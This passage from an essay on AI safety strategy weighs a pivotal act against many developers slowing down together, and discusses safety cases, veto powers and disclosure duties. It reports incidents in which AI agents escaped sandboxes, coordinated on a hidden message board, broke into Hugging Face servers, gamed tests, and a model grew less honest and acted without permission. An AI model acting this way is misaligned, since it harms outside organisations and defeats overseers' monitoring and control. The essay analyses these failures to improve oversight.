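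There is less evidence of a matching speedup in alignment. One good example of AI doing safety work comes from OpenAI's pause, when the company had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found flaws that nobody had known about. Some got out of their sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to contain them, and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and said the agents had found no easy way to escape while hiding their activity from its monitors.

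This suits AI well because it is easy to check whether the agent reaches the internet. It supports Christiano's view that checking work is often easier than doing it. It also fits Kosoy's objection, because containing a system is not the same as aligning it. No test that simple shows whether a model has the goals its developers intended, particularly if the model can recognise a test.

Amodei gives another reason for hope, which is that researchers now have better models to study. He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of that time couldn't deceive anyone or act coherently on their own, so studying them could teach researchers little about dangerous AI. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". If he is right, alignment research should now improve quickly, even without help from AI.

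Anthropic's waiting period also favours alignment directly, because it exempts safety work. Safety researchers can use the newest model for 14 days before others can use it to make the next model stronger. A 90-day wait would lengthen that head start. Christiano's argument depends on this kind of advantage if alignment is behind. However, somebody has to decide what counts as safety work, since some methods also make models stronger.

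Researchers could test whether the advantage is real by giving alignment and capabilities teams the same AI help and having outsiders judge how much more each team achieves. They should also check whether a safety method that AI discovers on one model still works on a much stronger model from the next generation. If it does, that would be good evidence for Christiano's view. If each generation needs a new method and AI finds it only after the model is in use, alignment is still behind, even if AI helps to write many papers.

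### Whether defenders are keeping up

Christiano's remaining hope is that aligned systems will patch the holes before an unaligned system can use them. While testing its defences, OpenAI found a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that much popular web software uses. An attacker could have run their own code on affected machines by sending malicious data. OpenAI reported the flaw, and Brotli's developers released new versions.

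That is a success for defence, but the fix was slow to reach users. Brotli's developers had corrected the mistake in their source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but they hadn't released a new version, so users went without the correction for more than half a year. AI made it faster to find the flaw, but people still had to publish the new version, and each organisation had to install it.

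A delay of that length uses up the four to seven months that defenders have before open-weight models catch up at cyberattacks. OpenAI could repair its own research systems in 11 days because it controlled them and had stopped work to do it, but a hospital that depends on an old program from a small supplier can't do the same.

Even Anthropic, which builds frontier AI, found more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems, according to Punto Informatico. Finding them is partly good news, since Anthropic can repair problems it knows about, but the number also suggests how much an intruder might have found at a company with fewer engineers and less money.

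The damage in 2026 was limited. OpenAI told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and Amodei acknowledges that the July attack hurt nobody and cost little. At the December meeting on the accord, officials and companies repeated the government's assessment that AI companies' recent discoveries about cryptography posed no immediate and widespread threat. So there is no sign yet that attackers are overwhelming defenders, though nobody has tested most defences against a highly capable system trying to do as much harm as possible.

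Measuring the share of machines on which people have repaired a serious flaw by the time an open-weight model can exploit it would settle this question. A rise in that share from one generation of models to the next would mean that the easy gains are disappearing, as Christiano predicted, while a fall would mean that AI is finding flaws faster than people can repair them.

### If danger comes before usefulness

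Someone who favours a pivotal act can welcome all these efforts and still ask how they would stop a developer who refuses to take part. Nothing in the table would stop such a developer in another country. Amodei says American laboratories are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. On that estimate, if every American company stopped tomorrow, someone outside the arrangement would reach the same point within about a year.

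This is one of the reasons Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. thezvi thinks the American lead is larger than that, and wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included everyone. For now, Amodei's plan depends on keeping China behind. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wants to do this through restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment, stronger protection against model theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation. So a plan for many companies to slow down together without a pivotal act still needs much of the security on Yudkowsky's list.

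Defenders of a pivotal act can also grant that AI improves smoothly and still reject Christiano's conclusion, because smooth progress doesn't guarantee that AI becomes useful before it becomes deadly. If, on a hypothetical scale of capability, AI can greatly help with alignment at 60 and can destroy the world at 80, slow progress between the two gives everyone more time to use the help. But if AI becomes deadly at 60 and isn't much help until 80, slow progress only means that humanity spends longer in danger without help.

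A slowdown does the most good if it comes before models become dangerous. On Amodei's account, models became worth studying only recently, and a misaligned swarm could do catastrophic damage within six to 12 months of September 2026. On these estimates, models become useful to study only shortly before they become dangerous. Six weeks matters more in a period that short than it would in a decade, but it is still not much time.

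Advocates of a pivotal act also need AI to become capable enough for their plan before it can escape from its developers unnoticed, and their plan requires a much stronger system. Christiano needs only systems that can do many smaller jobs, which ought to be possible at a lower level of capability. But he should then be able to name jobs that would reduce the risk enough, and researchers could check whether AI becomes able to do them before it becomes able to escape unnoticed.

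OpenAI's tests in September are the nearest thing to such a check so far. The agents did useful work by finding unknown flaws in the systems that held them, but they found those flaws by getting out. OpenAI's monitors could still see them do it. Christiano's order is holding if a later generation does better security work and the monitors still catch every escape, but not if a model gets out first and its developers learn of it afterwards from somebody else.

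## What each project owes when many continue

Without a pivotal act, humanity has to survive every AGI project for as long as it runs. A short calculation shows how much harder that is than surviving one project briefly. Suppose each project has a 2% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and suppose the risks are independent. These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones. If n projects run for t years, each with a yearly risk of p, the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is

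1 − (1 − p)^(nt)

One project running for two years therefore carries a risk of about 4%. Five projects running for ten years together carry a risk of about 64%. To keep their combined risk to 10%, each would have to reduce its yearly risk to about 0.2%.

| Projects | Yearly risk of each | Years | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2% | 2 | 4% |
| Five | 2% | 10 | 64% |
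| Five | 0.2% | 10 | 10% |
| Five | 0.2% for four, 2% for one | 10 | 25% |
| Five | None for one, 0.2% for three, 2% for one | 10 | 23% |

A single careless project raises the total risk from 10% to 25%. If the leading project eliminated its own risk, the total would fall only to 23%, but bringing the careless project up to the others' standard would return it to 10%. So accident standards have to bind the weakest project as well as the leader.

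The 4% figure understates the risk of a pivotal act because it leaves out the danger of the act itself and the rivals who would be running their own systems during those two years. Five projects running for two years carry a risk of about 18%. If the act that follows has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, the total is about 26%. Yudkowsky would accept a chance of just under 50% of killing more than a billion people, which would bring the total to about 59%, only slightly below the risk of letting all five projects run for ten years at 2% a year each.

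Real risks aren't independent either, because projects copy one another's methods and may all fail for the same reason. If they only ever fail together, five projects carry no more risk than one, about 18% over ten years. But competition and more capable systems may raise every project's yearly risk. The totals are therefore guesses. Still, unless projects fail only together, each has to be safer when there are more of them and they run for longer.

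### How one developer's failure reaches outsiders

The incidents of 2026 hurt organisations other than the companies that caused them. Outsiders therefore have a reason not to leave each company to set its own standards, as they could if its accidents hurt only itself.

OpenAI spent May and June of that year training research models it never intended to release. It intended most of the agents running on these models to work alone, without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent left the first message for other agents on 12 May, and another reached the internet on 26 May. An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July didn't know that the agents had built a message board. They repaired the affected service, which happened to erase the messages, and restarted the tests.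 The agents had a new message board within days.

The tests measured how well the models could break into software. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by an OpenAI model, and some tasks may have had no solution. Agents that got stuck looked for answers on other companies' systems. From 11 July they broke into Hugging Face, ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They did much of this to satisfy a check that OpenAI's version of the test didn't contain, so that work didn't raise their scores.

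Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm three days later. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible only when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so. The break-in was at Hugging Face, while OpenAI's customers lost no data and its products kept working.

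OpenAI concluded that training had rewarded some kinds of cheating, that agents rarely gave up on impossible tasks, and that they adopted goals from one another too readily. A few agents refused to take part and called the attack unethical. The company also hadn't applied the protections its customers already get to its internal tests. When it later ran the tests with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software, attempts to compromise infrastructure sometimes fell more than a hundredfold. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

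METR and Redwood Research published a separate 91-page analysis, but OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period covers the attack but not the warnings OpenAI missed in May, which other companies most need to understand.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that two Claude models and an internal model had breached three organisations during tests it had misconfigured, some as early as April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI's agents had also probed US government websites over the summer.

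Both companies were testing for dangerous abilities when their models got out. Keeping a model off the market therefore does little to protect outsiders if the developer is careless while testing it.

### Writing down what safety depends on

An adequate project writes down the assumptions its safety depends on. In the comments under Yudkowsky's document, Bensinger quotes a stricter requirement from MIRI's 2017 strategy, that developers may change their system only if they can still explain why its parts are safe together.

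OpenAI's tests relied on the assumption that most agents couldn't talk to one another or reach the internet. That stopped being true in May. Somebody at OpenAI had seen the evidence, but it didn't reach the people relying on the assumption. So a written list of assumptions isn't much use unless someone watches each one and the work that depends on it stops when it fails.

Even well-supported assumptions add up to a weak argument if there are enough of them. If a project's safety depends on five independent assumptions, each 90% likely to be true, the chance that all five hold is 59%. Similarly, Bensinger thinks that most alignment researchers assume away the difficult cases, and that a project is doomed once its researchers freely make several such assumptions.

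A safety case puts the assumptions and the evidence for them into one document. Anthropic has adopted a British government definition of it as a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) likewise describes it as an argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy.

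In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring structured safety documents earlier, before developers continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. A rule that applied only before release would not have covered the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, because OpenAI never meant to release it.

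*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜's article on a Chinese financial news site, explains the proposal, which is fairly detailed. The case has to cover how training shapes the model's behaviour, how the developer contains the model, and how it monitors what the model does. A different team member then writes a dissent, looking for flaws in the argument, and the training team has to answer it. If someone later finds a weakness that could invalidate the case, the developer must start pausing every affected run. It must also keep tamper-proof records of what the agents did.

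OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration because each new level of AI ability adds complexity, making it hard to match the rigor of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power. Its guidelines also leave out deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company had begun to use safety cases and was requiring a safety review before a model moved to its next stage.

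thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thinks these practices would be miles ahead of existing ones if OpenAI carried them all out, but still wouldn't amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He also worries about the habit of enumerating risks. That seems right, because a list contains only the dangers somebody has thought of, and few people would have listed agents in separate tests forming a group and attacking another company.

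Anthropic says a safety case should ideally put a limit on the probability of catastrophe. No developer could show from its record alone that it meets the illustrative target of 0.2% per project per year. Being 95% confident that the yearly risk is below 0.2% would take about 1,500 project-years without a catastrophe, or 300 years for five projects. So the evidence has to come from understanding why the system is safe, which makes it very important that someone other than the developer can examine the argument.

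### Who can stop a run

A safety case is of little use unless someone has the authority to act when it fails. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on an earlier set of rules, gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, whose engineers could advise against the launch but couldn't veto it, while the people who decided were under political pressure. The commentary proposes that a risky step should need the approval of four groups, and that any one of them should be able to halt work in an emergency.

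OpenAI's guidelines likewise give a veto to each senior reviewer, including the head of safety and the chief scientist. The leaders in charge of a run also answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. thezvi would also give vetoes to the board and members of the technical staff, so that one level of management doesn't hold them all. This would help if the senior managers were all worried about meeting the same launch date.

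Yudkowsky goes further and wants a board that won't object if the technical leaders delete the code. Pausing a run is much less painful than deleting a system that cost billions of dollars, so a company whose managers can't bear to pause for a week probably wouldn't delete anything.

Since August, OpenAI has also put the burden of proof on the people who want to continue. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm, they are supposed to pause the activity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. That is a substantial amount of extra computing, and a careless competitor can avoid it.

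Thirty minutes may also be too slow. In July, one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent gave it a six-minute deadline. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, by November OpenAI had a central control that could stop research work within 35 seconds of an order, without each research team having to build its own off switch. Somebody still has to give the order, though OpenAI eventually wants the most severe alerts to shut systems down automatically.

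OpenAI showed that it can cancel a release when it dropped GPT-6.1 Astra in September. The model had become less honest about its actions and sometimes went ahead without permission. As thezvi points out, GPT-6 Astra had come out less than a month earlier, which made it easier for OpenAI to skip a version. The decision would be harder if OpenAI were behind and the unsafe model would let it catch up.

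### Why failures need an audience

OpenAI's guidelines also call for telling affected outsiders as soon as possible and publishing the findings once an investigation ends. Disclosure is more valuable when several projects continue, because they may share the same weakness. OpenAI's agents first reached the internet in May, and Anthropic's breaches went back to April. If either company had recognised and reported its first failure at the time, the other would have had a good reason to check its own tests before July.

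thezvi wants a developer to count it as an incident when a model merely attempts something forbidden, even if a safeguard stops it. Aviation learns a great deal from near misses in much the same way. It would be especially useful here, because nobody can wait for a series of catastrophes to find out which precautions work.

Opponents can use a company's disclosures against it in court. Florida's attorney general asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT until third parties approved its safeguards, and quoted OpenAI's admissions that it doesn't fully understand its product and that the technology could threaten humanity. If disclosure is voluntary, the most honest developer attracts the lawsuits while the weakest project can stay silent. The duty to report therefore has to apply to every project, preferably with some protection for those that report promptly.

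### Whether a promise survives competition

All these standards take time or money, which gives companies a reason to abandon them when a rival gets close. Anthropic used to promise that it would pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped that promise and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

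A serious argument for the change is that a project that pauses alone can sacrifice a lot for a small gain in safety. If one of the five illustrative projects stops and the other four continue at 2% a year each, the ten-year risk falls only from 64% to about 55%. The benefit is smaller still if the project that stops was the most careful, and its customers and researchers may then move to a more reckless company.

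This voluntary commitment did not survive competition. Every developer can use the same argument, and if they all do, nobody pauses. The condition may also be very hard to meet, since a company could easily decide that a typical lead of about seven weeks isn't significant. A promise to pause would then lapse in a close race, just when developers are most tempted to cut corners.

Like Anthropic, OpenAI has made its standards depend on its rivals. In 2025, it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to AiNews. Under clauses like these, the least careful company could lower the standard for all the others. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts 12 companies with published safety policies, so there are many companies that could have this effect.

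A company can still hold back without having promised to. Anthropic said it would have ordered its six-week delay in the autumn regardless of any security incidents, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). That is better behaviour than the February policy suggested, but outsiders can't plan on such restraint while the company is free to change its mind.

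OpenAI has since argued for common standards, partly because its own pause in September put it at a competitive disadvantage. Its leaders proposed limiting how far AI may surpass human abilities and requiring developers to prove at each threshold that their safeguards are good enough. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first threshold would concern whether a developer can reliably monitor its models. Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, and asked other developers to make the same commitment.

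The proposal doesn't settle who would enforce the limits or offer a reliable way to tell when a model has reached one. OpenAI favours combining other tests with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories can't easily compare their perplexity scores and that the measure misses improvements from letting a model reason step by step. Outsiders can't check the scores OpenAI has published because they come from its internal code.

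Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a safety standards body by early 2027. This could be useful, but the most careless developer will probably not join a voluntary body. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), asks Congress for mandatory rules based on what a system can do. Such a law could at least cover an American company that had signed no voluntary agreement.

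For now, each company could promise a minimum that it keeps whatever its rivals do, such as never continuing a run while a severe alert is unresolved. It would also promise to go further, for example with a longer pause, once its rivals agreed to do the same. A careless competitor could still prevent the extra precautions by refusing to match them, but nobody could use that as an excuse to drop the basic ones.

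### Which aims still matter

A developer with no power to block other developers' AI doesn't need good judgement about humanity's distant future, any more than an aircraft manufacturer does. Its staff can run a safe laboratory even if they disagree about what an ideal world looks like.

Each project still has to care about the people its work endangers. A developer that means to coexist with others should also give up any ambition to gain a veto later. If it gets far enough ahead to dominate them, Yudkowsky's demand for a commitment to the common good becomes urgent again.

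On his blog, thezvi quotes Sean Heelan and disagrees with him about how much harm a developer may risk. Heelan thinks that before companies do any training, they should be able to guarantee it won't interfere with other people's systems, and that if they find this hard, it is their problem. thezvi would accept some risk of interference if the company could easily pay for the possible damage and did pay for any that occurred. He regards damage with no upper limit as a very different matter.

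thezvi's distinction seems the better rule for ordinary accidents. Nobody demands that lorry companies guarantee never to hit a wall, only that they drive carefully and carry insurance. But a company can't compensate anybody for human extinction, and no insurer could either. For that kind of risk Heelan's demand is closer to the mark, even though a literal guarantee is probably impossible.

### Whether developers can learn from their mistakes

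The best objection to strict standards is that developers can recover from most failures by releasing a system gradually, finding out what goes wrong and fixing it. For example, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that misbehaved in ways the company's earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests, added monitoring and then restored limited access. It took the experience as support for learning through gradual use. If all failures are as recoverable as this one, requiring a long safety case before each run mostly delays finding the real problems.

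OpenAI published that account on 20 July, the same day it linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face. People recovered from that failure too, and OpenAI learned more from it than from its earlier planning. So the argument is fairly strong for the systems of 2026.

However, some failures may leave no opportunity to learn. OpenAI accepts this in principle. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives priority to severe risks whose harm would be "instantaneous or irremediable". Engineers in other fields have long had to build things that work the first time. The physicist whose former colleagues made missile guidance systems gives the example of a sensor for a probe that flies through the sun's outer atmosphere. The engineers could test its resistance to heat and radiation on Earth, but it had to work on its first real flight. He thinks AGI will eventually be in the same position,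 when it first gets an opportunity to take power that people couldn't take back.

The physicist was answering Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who had suggested that people worried about AI should write a detailed specification of perhaps 300 pages, as engineers do. He agrees that AGI needs engineering of this quality, but doesn't see how anyone could write the specification. A bridge designer knows how much the bridge may sway, but nobody in 1994 could have written down everything Jeff Bezos should do to build Amazon, because nobody had yet imagined some of its businesses. Telling an AGI only what it mustn't do, such as break the law, doesn't solve the problem, because nobody knows how to make sure it obeys in every new situation.

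One commenter thought the physicist was asking too much. The commenter argued that engineers could make a model resist certain kinds of attack 99.99% of the time, and that this would help even if it didn't solve everything, as good brakes help without making traffic safe. The physicist replied that reliability in familiar conditions is different from robustness in new ones, since a car can be almost perfectly reliable on a warm, dry indoor track and still fail in cold rain. At the time, despite years of work, nobody had built a language model whose safeguards users couldn't get around.

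He also doubts that gradual progress removes the difficulty. If people feared that a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere, they wouldn't learn much by first testing one with a tenth of the yield and then one with a fifth, because the first test to reveal the danger might be the one that ignited the atmosphere.

The comparison is alarming but a little too strict. A partly misaligned AI may show warning signs while it is less capable, as OpenAI's agents did for two months before July, whereas a small bomb gives no sign that it will ignite the atmosphere. The commenter is also right that narrow precautions are worth having. But warning signs help only if people notice them and act. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several and failed to act on others.

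The required standard should depend on whether a developer could undo a failure, and the developer should have to show before the run that it could. In July, eight days passed between the start of the break-in at Hugging Face and the alert that led OpenAI to its own agents. By then, the agents also had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. These agents were trying to pass a test, but a more capable system that was trying to stay hidden could have used those eight days to make recovery impossible.
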